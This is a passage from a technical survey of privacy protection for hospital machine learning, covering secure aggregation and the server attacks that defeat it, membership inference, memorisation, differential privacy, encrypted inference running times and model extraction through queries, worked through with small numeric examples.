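In the original protocol, each pair of clients shares a seed, so 1,000 clients need almost 500,000 seeds. Dropouts create extra work because the server has to regenerate the mask each missing client shared with every remaining client. In Bonawitz and colleagues' benchmark with 500 clients and 100,000 weights, the server took 2 seconds when nobody dropped out and 143 seconds when 30 per cent did. A 2020 version called SecAgg+ reduced the work by having each client share seeds with only a small random set of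 other clients.

Recent designs mostly aim to reduce the number of messages. In *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025), each client sends a single message per round, protected by both masks and homomorphic encryption. The scheme withstands a server that colludes with all but two of the clients, which is the most collusion that any scheme revealing the sum can withstand. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) needs only one set-up, even if the participants change. *NFSA* (Zhou, 2026) removes the need for the server to forward secret data between clients.

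*DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) replaces the masks with secret sharing. Each client splits its update into shares for a small committee of other clients. Each committee member adds up the shares it receives, just as the hospitals added shares of 7 and 5 earlier, and the server combines the committee's totals. With 100,000 clients and 100,000 weights, this was 4.6 times as fast as the best earlier one-message protocol. But it puts extra load on the committee members, who in the most demanding case, with a million clients and a million weights, would each have to download over 12 gigabytes per round. A larger committee cuts this to about 269 megabytes and still leaves the protocol at least three times as fast as the earlier one.

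Three hospitals need only three seeds and are nearly always online, so they gain little from this speed. For them, protection against a dishonest server matters more. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) adapts SecAgg+ to brain recordings, with 10, 40 or 70 simulated institutions. It also adds a way to verify the server's sum, using a separate party called a notary.

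Suppose the notary announces a random multiplier, 3. The hospitals send it 3 · 5 = 15, 3 · 8 = 24 and 3 · 2 = 6, and the notary publishes the total, 45. If the server claims the sum is 16, everyone can see that 3 · 16 is not 45. With a single weight, the notary could divide by 3 to get each update. In a real model, every weight has its own multiplier and each hospital sends one combined number, so the notary learns much less.

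Rajabi and Toorani call this check lightweight because the multipliers are public before the server announces its result. If two weights have the multipliers 3 and 2, the server can add 2 to the first weight and subtract 3 from the second without changing the total. The server also tells the notary which hospitals took part, so it can leave one out and still pass the check.

### What the sum still reveals

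Secure aggregation combines the hospitals' updates and hides which hospital contributed what. In FedSGD, the combined update is the gradient of one large batch containing every hospital's patients. If a neuron fires for only one patient across all three hospitals, the division from the last section still recovers that patient's exact record, but not which hospital it came from. This happens less often than with a single hospital's batch, because more patients might make the neuron fire.

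The hospitals see these results too, because they can get the average update by subtracting the old model from each new one. Homomorphic encryption can hide the intermediate models from the server, but not from hospitals that decrypt them to continue training.

A sum over a small group does little to hide each member's value, as in the earlier example of two hospitals' infection counts. If C drops out, the sum is 13, and A can subtract its own 5 to find that B's update was 8. B can find A's update the same way, so a federation of three should abandon the round if one hospital drops out, even though a threshold of t = 2 would let it finish.

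An observer may also be able to work out a client's update by comparing rounds. Suppose all three hospitals take part in one round and the sum is 15, then C misses the next round and the sum is 13. If A and B sent the same updates both times, C's was 2. Updates normally change along with the model, but late in training the model may barely change between rounds. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an earlier attack in which the server keeps the model from changing by sending out the same one every round. The server can then solve for each client's update from many different sums, provided it knows who took part and clients use the same data each time. Pasquini and colleagues consider this impractical for large phone networks, but hospitals take part repeatedly and may well train on the same records each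 time.

An attacker may not need the whole update. In *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023), Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz recovered from the sums only the combinations of weights that their attack used. They could then tell whether a record was in a client's data more accurately than if they had first reconstructed the full updates.

### Different models for different hospitals

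The security proof covers how the protocol adds the updates, but a malicious server can influence the updates themselves, because each hospital computes its update from the model the server sends. Pasquini and colleagues showed that this is enough to defeat secure aggregation. The server sends the real model to its target and sends everyone else altered models that produce updates of zero, whatever data those hospitals hold. If B is the target, the sum is 0 + 8 + 0, and the server has B's exact update. The attack works with any number of clients, even if the aggregation protocol is perfect.

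A hospital that computes an update of zero will probably notice, and can refuse to send it. If enough hospitals refuse, the server cannot complete the round. But Pasquini and colleagues describe a subtler attack, in which the server suppresses only a few entries of the update (as few as two in their experiments) and uses them to test whether the target's data contain a particular record. An update with a few zeros looks normal, so the hospitals need a way to check that they all received the same model.

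The hospitals could each sign a fingerprint of the model they received and compare fingerprints before sending any updates. This may take an extra round of messages, which matters little to them. Alternatively, they can generate each mask from both the shared seed and the model, which needs no extra messages. If A and B have the same model, A adds 20, B subtracts 20, and the masks cancel. If their models differ, A might add 20 while B subtracts 64, leaving the server with a meaningless total.

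Both remedies require genuine public keys, and neither stops a server from sending the same malicious model to everyone. They also don't suit asynchronous federated learning, in which clients work on different versions of the model by design, and Pasquini and colleagues leave that case open. A protocol described as secure against malicious servers may include neither remedy. For example, Rajabi and Toorani's version for malicious servers checks keys and participant lists but has no step that compares the models.

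### Guessing an update from the sum

Even an honest-but-curious server can learn something about one client from a single sum. *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a server that knows two possible updates can tell which one a client sent. The tests used between 60 and 90 clients, each with an equal share of the data. On US income data, the server could get both its false positive and false negative rates down to 0.5 per cent.

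The other clients' updates act as noise that hides the client's own. This noise may hide any single weight well, but the server can combine weak evidence from all of them. Ngo and colleagues estimate that, with d weights and n other clients, the two most distinguishable updates differ by at least

Δ ≥ 2 · √(d/n)

where Δ is measured in standard deviations of the noise. The income model had 210 weights. With 59 other clients, Δ is at least 2 · √(210/59), or about 3.8. A server that picks the nearer candidate is wrong only if the noise exceeds half that distance, which happens about 3 per cent of the time. Quadrupling the number of clients only halves the distance, and most neural networks have far more weights than the federation has clients. The formula assumes many clients, so it gives no exact figure for three hospitals, but they clearly cannot expect two other updates to provide much cover.

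The experiment favored the attacker. The server had exact copies of both candidate updates, and the researchers had searched thousands of simulated updates for the pair easiest to tell apart. The candidates were also whole updates, whereas adding or removing one patient would usually change a hospital's update much less. The result refutes the claim that summing alone guarantees privacy, but it does not show that a server could routinely identify patients. The researchers also tested only the first round, and a server that observes later rounds will have more evidence.

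Some federated learning designs add deliberate noise. In *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026), each client adds random noise to its update and then splits the result into secret shares for several servers, so that only the noisy total becomes readable. If the server may be malicious, the clients have to add the noise. Pasquini and colleagues point out that a server that is supposed to add it after summing can leave it out.

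## What the finished model reveals, and differential privacy

Suppose the three hospitals train their readmission model with a flawless MPC protocol and open only the final weights. The security proof does not limit what those weights reveal, because they are the agreed output. The same weights produced by federated learning would reveal the same things about the patients. Hospitals that release a model therefore need separate protection for it, however they trained it.

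### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference works on finished models because a model's predictions are usually slightly more confident for records it was trained on. An attacker who has a patient's record runs it through the model, then compares the prediction's confidence with that of similar models whose training data the attacker knows.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured how well this works against individual patients. For each of seven clinical datasets they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so about 100 models had seen any given record and 100 had not. They gave each record a score:

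AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence, measured in log-odds, among models trained on the record. μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation among models trained without it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The score is the probability that a model trained on the record has higher confidence about it than a model trained without it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose the mean log-odds for a patient are 2.0 with her record and 1.2 without it (about 88 and 77 per cent confidence). If both standard deviations are 0.5, her score is Φ(0.8/0.71), or about 0.87.

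Averaged over all records, the attack did little better than guessing. But every dataset contained a small group of patients who were far more exposed, and for some the attack was almost always right. Knolle and colleagues took each patient's highest score across their records. This inflates the figures a little, since chance alone moves a score near 0.5 by about 0.04, but not enough to explain scores of 0.95. Larger models exposed more people. On a set of skin images, no patient reached 0.95 with the smallest network, but about one in ten did with a large pretrained one.

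One of the seven models, which resembles the hospitals' own, used 64 facts about each emergency patient to predict whether they would be admitted. Patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared among the most exposed 1 per cent of records more than twice as often as in the whole dataset. In a set of mammograms, suspicious findings were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records. A model has to learn a rare pattern from only a few patients, so each of them leaves a larger trace in it than patients who share a common pattern with thousands of others.

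The attacker normally needs to have the patient's record already, which limits the harm. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) warns that membership inference would be far more worrying if it worked with much less information. In Knolle and colleagues' emergency data, some patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker knew only basics such as their age, sex, complaint and vital signs.

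### Records that a model repeats

A model that generates text can also repeat parts of its training data. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health with the identifying details deliberately left in. When they prompted the model with text from those records, its 10,000 responses contained 3,192 pieces of protected health information that matched the source notes, including 901 names. Most of the rest were dates and ages, some of which a model might guess. A manual check of 200 responses found 30 identifying details that the automatic detector had missed, and 98 other sensitive items, such as histories of substance use. Similar software that hospitals use to remove identifiers before training is likely to miss some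 too.

Stopping training early would not have solved the problem. Li and colleagues tracked a second model through training and found that memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass over the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) found much less memorisation in a model that predicts the next event in a patient's coded health record. The researchers added a random letter, A or B, to the end of each of 228,508 training records. Because the letter is random, a model can predict it better than chance only if it has memorised something about that patient. The model's AUC was 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for others. When the researchers deliberately overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, it recovered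 the letters almost perfectly.

The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues' model was about 160 times larger than Stibbe and colleagues' and learned from far fewer records, which made memorisation easier. Hospitals that fine-tune a large language model on a few thousand discharge summaries are closer to Li and colleagues' situation. The 0.549 is also an average, so it could hide a few badly exposed patients, as Knolle and colleagues describe.

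### Why more released models help an attacker

After fifty rounds of federated learning, a hospital has seen fifty models. MPC can reveal only the final model, or keep that in secret shares too. Seeing the earlier models can't make an attack harder, because the attacker can ignore them.

Comparing two releases can isolate the data that changed between them, just as comparing the sums from two rounds can expose one hospital's update. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (2022) applies this idea to models that a company retrains on new data. Its attacks identify the newly added records better when they use both the old and new models.

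An attacker can also combine small clues from many rounds. The loss on a patient's record tends to fall further during training if the model is learning from that record. The difference in one round may be too small to notice, but an attacker who has the model from every round can track the loss throughout training. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the average gap between training records and others widened considerably after about 60 rounds. It also found that defences against overfitting, which mainly protect the final model, do little against attacks that use the whole sequence of models. If only some hospitals defend themselves, their patients can become easier to distinguish from the other hospitals' patients, because the two groups of hospitals train differently.

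### Limiting the influence of one record

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much one person's data can change the distribution of a result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

The training method must be randomized, and the probabilities refer to its random choices. The condition must hold in both directions, so it covers adding a record as well as removing one. It applies regardless of what else the attacker knows or which attack they use.

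If δ is zero, seeing the result can multiply an attacker's odds that a record was in the data by at most exp(ε). The table shows the highest certainty this allows for attackers who start at 50 per cent and at 1 per cent.

| ε | exp(ε) | Starting at 50 per cent | Starting at 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
| 3 | 20 | 95 per cent | 17 per cent |
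| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97 per cent | 97 per cent |

δ allows for rare results that break this limit. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the probability that the guarantee may not hold. δ should be well below one divided by the number of records. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.001, a method that published one complete record at random would satisfy the definition, because each patient would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure.

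### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In the training step from the MPC section, the three patients' gradients were 0.6, −0.6 and −0.6. DP-SGD first clips each gradient to a fixed limit, say 0.5, giving 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. It then adds random noise to their sum, −0.5. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is a chosen multiple of the limit. If the noise is 0.2, the noisy sum is −0.3 and the average is −0.1. With a step size of 0.5, the weight moves from 0.4 to 0.45, rather than to 0.5 as it would without clipping or noise.

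With clipping, adding or removing any one patient, however unusual, changes the sum by at most 0.5, and the program scales the noise to that limit. Because the noise does not have to grow with the batch, large datasets lose less accuracy than small ones.

In a model with many weights, DP-SGD shrinks all of a patient's gradients by the same factor until the length of the gradient vector is within the limit. This doesn't stop the division attack on a single patient, because the ratios between the gradients stay the same. The patient with the record (64, 1, 2.3) produced a gradient of −12.8 for age and −0.2 for the bias. With a limit of 1, these shrink to about −1.0 and −0.016, and dividing the unrounded figures still gives 64. But adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 hides the −0.016, so the division no longer recovers the age.

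Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, tested DP-SGD against gradient inversion on images. DP-SGD greatly reduced what the attacker could reconstruct but moderately lowered accuracy. A variant that replaced the noise with a penalty term in the loss function preserved accuracy but did not stop the attack.

### A record, a patient or a hospital

A stated ε means little without the unit it protects. Most medical DP-SGD protects one record, but patients often have several. As a general rule, a patient with k records gets a guarantee of k · ε, along with a larger δ. The mammography dataset that Knolle and colleagues used has 360,159 images from 19,429 women, or about 19 each, so an ε of 1 per image gives the average woman an ε of about 19. In their tests, the attack on some patients succeeded more often at ε = 1 than the guarantee for a single record would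 allow. They recommend calculating the guarantee per patient, which requires linking each patient's records. If a patient has attended two of the three hospitals, the calculation has to include the records at both.

A federation can also protect a whole client, so that nobody can tell whether it took part. Each client then clips its entire update, and the noise must be large enough to hide that update. This suits a million phones with one owner each. With three hospitals, the noise would have to hide a contribution that might be a third of the data, and it would probably ruin the model.

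Hospitals therefore usually protect records or patients, which takes more computation because the program has to clip each gradient separately. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025), record-level protection made training take 4.1 times as long.

### Where the noise is added

In central DP, a trusted collector sums the clients' exact contributions and adds noise once. In local DP, each client adds enough noise to protect itself before sending anything. Independent noise partly cancels when summed, so the standard deviation of the total noise grows with the square root of the number of clients. If 100 clients each add noise with standard deviation s, the sum carries √100 · s = 10s, ten times what a trusted collector would add.

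Secure aggregation avoids most of this waste. Since the server sees only the sum, each client can add a tenth of the noise, and the total is √100 · s/10 = s. This is called distributed DP. The masks cancel only in whole-number arithmetic, so designers round the updates and draw the noise from discrete distributions. Wei and colleagues' survey includes several of these distributions.

| | Who adds the noise | Total for 100 clients | Total for 3 hospitals | Main assumption |
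|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The collector | s | s | The collector is honest |
| Local | Each client, in full | 10s | 1.7s | None about other parties |
| Distributed | Each client, in part | s | s | Enough clients add their part and keep it secret |
| Inside MPC | The computing parties, jointly | s | s | Collusion stays below the threshold |

Distributed noise works less well in a small federation. To reach a total of s, each of the three hospitals adds noise of 0.58s. If two collude, they can subtract their own noise, leaving only 0.58s to protect the third hospital's patients. To keep s in place despite this, each hospital would have to add the full s itself, as in local DP. With 100 clients, 0.71s remains even if half collude, and the other half can restore the total to s by each adding about 1.4 times as much noise.

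MPC solves this problem by generating the noise in secret shares. Each party contributes random numbers, and the protocol combines them into noise that no party knows, so colluding parties below the threshold cannot subtract it. Pentyala uses this approach and reports results similar to those of central DP, without a trusted collector.

### Does hiding the intermediate models lower ε?

Programs normally calculate ε by combining the privacy losses from all the training steps. The standard calculation assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that federated learning does disclose these models, while other training usually releases only the final one. An ε calculated this way for federated training therefore already accounts for the release of a model in every round.

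It is hard to prove that using MPC to hide all but the last model gives a smaller ε. According to *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024), the general theorem that gives a better bound applies only to convex problems, which include logistic regression but not deep neural networks. *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a loss function for which the standard bound is exact even if the attacker sees only the final model. This rules out a better bound that holds for every loss function, although the constructed one is contrived and an ordinary network may well leak less.

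For logistic regression, MPC allows a simpler approach because the model stays secret during training. Pentyala's protocol trains on secret shares without noise, then adds noise once to the final weights before revealing them. It rescales every record and penalises large weights to limit how much one record can change the result. Federated learning cannot wait until the end to add noise, because clients see the earlier models during training.

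### How much accuracy the noise costs

Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 medical studies and concluded that models often remain clinically useful at an ε of about 10 but lose substantial accuracy near 1, especially if the dataset is small or varied. In one study of tabular data, the AUC for diagnosis fell from about 98 per cent without DP to 92 at ε = 10 and 70 at ε = 1. This AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.

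The model's starting weights make a large difference. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained the same network from several sets of starting weights on five chest X-ray datasets. The table gives the average AUC in per cent, with ε counted per X-ray.

| Starting weights | Without DP | ε ≤ 9 | ε ≤ 1 |
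|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.9 | 52.9 | 52.1 |
| Trained on labelled everyday photographs | 84.6 | 72.6 | 66.8 |
| Trained on unlabelled everyday photographs | 85.7 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Trained on other chest X-rays | 87.1 | 83.0 | 82.1 |
| Trained on other chest X-rays with DP | 84.4 | 77.9 | 77.2 |

A network that already recognises chest X-rays has less to learn from the noisy gradients. But the best starting weights came from training on 153,255 X-rays without DP, so the patients in those images have no guarantee. Protecting them as well lowers accuracy by about five more points. The table also shows that loosening the guarantee may recover little accuracy. With the best starting weights, most of the loss occurred at ε ≤ 9, and tightening the limit to 1 lowered accuracy by only another point.

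The noise can also affect some patients more than others. Few of the studies in Mohammadi and colleagues' review checked for this, but several of those that did found that DP widened accuracy gaps between groups. Rare patterns are hard to learn if training must hide each record that contains them.

### What a large ε guarantees

An ε of 8 limits each record's influence, but too loosely to rule out a nearly certain identification, as the earlier table shows. Real attackers may learn much less than the limit allows. Auditors test how much an attacker could learn by planting an unusual record and checking whether they can detect it in the trained model. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that such audits of DP-SGD have produced estimates close to the theoretical ε, in some cases using only the final model. Hospitals therefore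 can't safely assume that a large ε greatly overstates the risk.

Modi and colleagues also developed a filter that drops outlying records during training. It doesn't change the proven ε, which is the only guarantee, but existing audits of the filtered models measure an ε close to zero. The researchers accept that the filter may improve privacy, or that the audits may miss some privacy leaks.

A model can reveal facts about groups of people even when ε is very small. If the readmission model shows that patients with high creatinine are often readmitted, an insurer can apply that pattern to someone whose record was never in the training data. Differential privacy allows this inference because the model would have shown the same pattern without any one patient's record.

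## Protecting the patient and the model when the model is used

Federated learning specifies how the hospitals compute a model's weights. It does not protect patients whose data are later run through the model. Training under MPC does not automatically protect them either. In *Privacy-preserving dataset combination and Lasso regression for healthcare predictions*, van Egmond, Spini and colleagues (2021) built an MPC protocol that lets a Dutch hospital and a health insurer train a model together, but they intended the finished model for use on unencrypted data.

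### Who holds the model, and who sees the patient

Federated learning normally leaves every hospital with a copy of the model. A doctor can run that copy on the hospital's own computers, so a new patient's data stay there. But Kanpak and colleagues point out that anyone with a readable copy can inspect the model, use it without limit, pass it on and attack it for traces of the training data. Three hospitals that built the model together may accept this among themselves, but they may not want to give a copy to every outside clinic that asks for a prediction. *PrivDNN* (2026) also notes that sending the model to the data holder protects the data but not the model.

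If hospital A hosts the model instead, the clinic has to send A the patient's record in a form that A can read.

Hospitals that have already trained separate models can also keep them separate and combine only their predictions. Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Federated Inference*, using small photographs divided among five participants. Averaging the participants' predictions gave 57 per cent accuracy when they held moderately different kinds of images, but only 29 per cent when their images differed drastically. The best single model reached 41 per cent in both cases. Hospitals using this method would still have to show each other either the patient's data or their models, unless they computed the predictions under MPC.

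### One private prediction, step by step

Suppose hospital A holds a small neural network and the clinic has a patient with 3 earlier admissions and 2 chronic conditions. The network has two neurons, followed by a final score:

First neuron: 4 · 3 − 5 · 2 − 6 = −4, which ReLU turns into 0

Second neuron: 2 · 3 + 1 · 2 − 3 = 5, which ReLU leaves at 5

Score: 0.3 · 0 + 0.2 · 5 + 0.1 = 1.1

Many two-party systems use homomorphic encryption for the linear steps and MPC for the rest. *Jaguar* (Jeong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one. The clinic encrypts the 3 and the 2 under its own key and sends them to A. Since A knows the weights, it only has to multiply ciphertexts by ordinary numbers and add the results, which is the least computationally demanding kind of homomorphic arithmetic. A now has an encrypted −4, from which it subtracts a random number, 30, before returning the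 result. The clinic decrypts this to get −34, which is 67 modulo 101. The clinic's 67 and A's 30 are now secret shares of −4, and neither party knows the −4.

The two parties then compute the ReLU on their shares, using a comparison like those in training, and get fresh shares of the result. For the next layer, the clinic encrypts its new shares, and A adds its own shares to them before applying the weights. The final score is in tenths, so 11 stands for 1.1.

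| | Clinic's share | Hospital A's share | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron before ReLU | 67 | 30 | −4 |
| Second neuron before ReLU | 26 | 80 | 5 |
| First neuron after ReLU | 44 | 57 | 0 |
| Second neuron after ReLU | 12 | 94 | 5 |
| Score in tenths | 42 | 70 | 11 |

Finally, A sends its 70 to the clinic, which adds 42 and gets 11, representing a score of 1.1. The clinic can apply the sigmoid to this score locally to get a risk of 75 per cent. Seeing the score reveals nothing more than the probability does, since anyone who knows the probability can calculate the score. A logistic regression, which has no hidden neurons, therefore needs no comparisons when the clinic is allowed to see the score. Hospital A learns neither the patient's data nor the prediction.

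If the three hospitals trained their model under MPC and never revealed the weights, no single hospital can do the multiplications this way. Instead, a doctor at A splits the patient's features into shares for all three hospitals. The hospitals multiply the shared features by the shared weights, as they did in training, and B and C send A their shares of the score. Seo and colleagues' system works like this and keeps the inputs and models secret even if all but one of the parties collude, provided every party follows the protocol.

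The steps differ greatly in how much communication they need. In Seo and colleagues' system, the parties can multiply a whole matrix in a fixed number of rounds, although the traffic grows with the size of the matrix. The number of rounds for a ReLU grows with the number of bits in each value, and the softmax function, which transformers use throughout, needs several rounds of approximation. Linear layers therefore need few rounds, but they can still take most of the computing time. When Jeong and colleagues profiled Cheetah, a two-party system from 2022, on a standard image network, encrypted convolutions took 97 of the 121 seconds. Their own system cuts the total to 32 seconds for the same prediction. It does its encrypted arithmetic modulo powers of two, so a computer can reduce a number by dropping its leading bits, and it rescales fractions while they are still encrypted, which shortens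 the comparisons that follow.

### What the protocol leaves visible

Jeong and colleagues treat the network's architecture and the sizes of its layers as public. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for transformers, the networks behind language models. Most hide both the input and the weights, but the architecture and the length of the input usually stay visible. A long discharge summary may suggest a complicated stay. A clinic can pad every summary to the same length, but this adds computation. The host also knows which clinic sent each request and when.

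Of the 62 systems, 55 assume honest-but-curious parties and only four withstand malicious ones. In the others, a host could swap in different weights, and the clinic would have no proof that its prediction came from the agreed model.

### Running times for small models and images

A readmission model that uses a few dozen facts about each patient would probably be smaller than the smallest network Seo and colleagues timed, which has about 789,000 weights. That network takes well under a millisecond to run without encryption. Under MPC, with all parties on one laptop and no network connection between them, it took 72 milliseconds with two parties, 108 with three and 268 with five.

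In practice, the parties are in different places, and the distance between them can matter more than computing power. The table shows how long one prediction takes. LeNet is a small image network, and the two ResNets are larger ones. Seo and colleagues used rented cloud machines with two virtual processors each, and Jeong and colleagues used Intel Xeon server processors with four threads.

| Source | Network | Parties | Connection | Time |
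|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | LeNet | 3 | One data-centre zone, 4.9 Gbps | 0.31 s |
| Seo and colleagues | LeNet | 3 | London, Paris and Stockholm, 0.9–2.7 Gbps | 9.1 s |
| Seo and colleagues | LeNet | 3 | Sweden, South Korea and South Africa, 95–180 Mbps | 84 s |
| Seo and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 3 | One data-centre zone, 4.9 Gbps | 6.2 s |
| Seo and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 3 | London, Paris and Stockholm, 0.9–2.7 Gbps | 44 s |
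| Jeong and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 2 | 384 MB/s, 0.3 ms round trip | 32 s |
| Jeong and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 2 | 62.5 MB/s, 20 ms round trip | 52 s |

Each ResNet-50 prediction also moved 962 MiB between the two parties. In another of Seo and colleagues' tests, between Seoul and Stockholm, LeNet took 73 seconds. That is enough time for nearly 300 round trips at about a quarter of a second each, so a faster processor would hardly help. Three hospitals in one city could run a small model while the doctor waits, but a federation spread over several continents could not.

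Processing many patients together requires less computation per patient. *Privacy-preserving breast cancer recurrence prediction based on homomorphic encryption* describes a two-party system, tested on two PCs with a 1 Gbps connection, in which one ciphertext holds 4,096 numbers. Each patient's 70 inputs are padded to 128, so the clinic can send data for 32 patients in one ciphertext. Batching suits a nightly list of discharges better than an emergency.

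Faster programs speed up secure predictions only until the network connection becomes the limit. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a two-server system, simulated on one workstation with one graphics card (GPU) per server and a 1 Gbps link. A custom GPU program made the whole prediction 2.9 to 4.3 times faster than a version in PyTorch, a common machine-learning toolkit. But the servers still exchanged about 1 MB per prediction, which took about 8.1 milliseconds, and a faster GPU would not shorten that exchange.

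### Running times for transformers

Private inference on language models is much slower. Das and colleagues collected published results for models with roughly 7 to 13 billion weights. Each result is for one token, and a model that writes text must repeat the computation for every further token.

| System | Parties | Setting | Time per token | Traffic per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (2024) | 2 and a dealer | GPUs, excluding preparation | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB |
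| PUMA (2023) | 3 | 20 Gbps local network | 164 s | 2.1 GB |
| BumbleBee (2025) | 2 | Ordinary processors | 832 s | 5.6 GB |

At PUMA's speed, generating a 100-token summary would take about four and a half hours. A model that only classifies a discharge summary needs a single pass, though a long input makes that pass slower.

SIGMA looks fastest partly because its time excludes the preparation. It uses function secret sharing, in which a dealer splits a function such as a comparison into two keys. Each party applies its key to a masked number and gets a share of the answer with little communication. But the keys for one query take 255 to 419 GB, and sending even the smaller set over a 9.4 Gbps connection would take over three and a half minutes.

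The table therefore doesn't rank the three systems. Das and colleagues checked every pair of their 62 systems for differences in threat model, workload, accuracy and accounting, and found that only one of the 1,891 pairs was directly comparable. They also found that the largest model run under conventional full protection has stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024. For a model with 70 billion weights, they project between two minutes and several hours per token, compared with tens of milliseconds without encryption.

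Newer systems are faster, but not by enough to close that gap. BOLT, a two-party system from 2024, combined homomorphic encryption with MPC for BERT, a much smaller language model. In *EncFormer*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) use the same combination with graphics cards and report speedups of 1.3 to 9.8 times over earlier systems of this type. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) runs an eight-billion-weight model entirely under homomorphic encryption. This avoids MPC's many rounds of messages, but the server must do all the encrypted arithmetic.

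Hospitals can avoid most of this computation if only a small part of the model is secret. In Kanpak and colleagues' system, everyone has the same public language model, and the participants jointly train only a final linear layer, which stays encrypted. The clinic runs the public part on its own computer and encrypts the 768 numbers it outputs. With ten participants and four possible diagnoses, a server using one processor core can return encrypted scores in 2.6 seconds. Returning only the name of the most likely diagnosis makes the model harder to copy, but it takes 443 seconds because the server has to compare the scores under encryption.

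### Copying a model through its answers

If the clinic is allowed to ask a logistic regression for exact risks based on age, earlier admissions and creatinine, it can recover the whole model with four questions. It first asks about an imaginary patient with a zero for all three inputs, and the log-odds of the answer are the model's bias. It then sets each input to 1 in turn, keeping the others at zero, and the change in the log-odds from the first answer is that input's weight. MPC cannot prevent this, because the clinic uses only answers it is entitled to receive.

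The same method recovers the final layer of Kanpak and colleagues' model from 769 answers, one more than the layer's 768 inputs. They also cite an attack that recovered the last layer of a commercial language model through its public interface for a few tens of dollars.

If the clinic sees only the predicted class, it has to search for the points where the prediction changes. It can raise the creatinine until "low risk" becomes "high risk", then repeatedly halve the interval to locate the boundary. Kanpak and colleagues found that a copy with 90 per cent fidelity needs 16 to 260 times as many answers this way. At 443 seconds each, even 16 times 769 answers would occupy one processor core for about two months. If the host used more cores or a graphics card to answer faster, the attack would also be faster.

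The host of an ordinary model can watch for strange queries, such as one for a patient aged zero with no creatinine, but a host that receives only ciphertexts can't. It can still limit how many queries each clinic makes, though clinics that collude can pool their allowances. A clinic can also encrypt values far outside the range the protocol expects. In Kanpak and colleagues' system, the encrypted comparison may then return a number that depends on the scores, rather than a class. A protocol could require clinics to prove that their inputs are in range without revealing them, but this system does not include such proofs.

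Asking the same question repeatedly can endanger the encryption key. The scheme that Kanpak and colleagues use returns each answer with a little random noise, which hides information about the key. At the settings they tested, a clinic colluding with the server could average out the noise and recover the key after about 500,000 repetitions. The researchers recommend much larger noise, which the system can tolerate because it returns only a class.

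A copied model does not necessarily expose the patients whose data it was trained on. When Kanpak and colleagues gave an attacker their model's final layer in readable form, membership inference did no better than guessing. That layer is small and they trained it only briefly, so a larger copied network could leak more.

### When two institutions must answer together

With vertically split data, no hospital can take a copy of the model and use it alone. *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Health Insurance Fraud Detection Using Vertical Federated Learning* gives a typical split, in which the hospital has diagnosis and procedure codes and the insurer has payments for the same people. To make a prediction, as *PRIVEE* (2025) describes, each institution runs its own part of the model on its own columns and sends the resulting list of numbers, called an embedding, to a coordinator, which joins the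 embeddings and runs the last part of the model.

Both institutions must therefore be online for every new patient. The hospital also has to tell the insurer which patient it is asking about, and the request alone may reveal that the patient is ill. Hiding the patient's identity would require a protocol that processes every record in the insurer's table.

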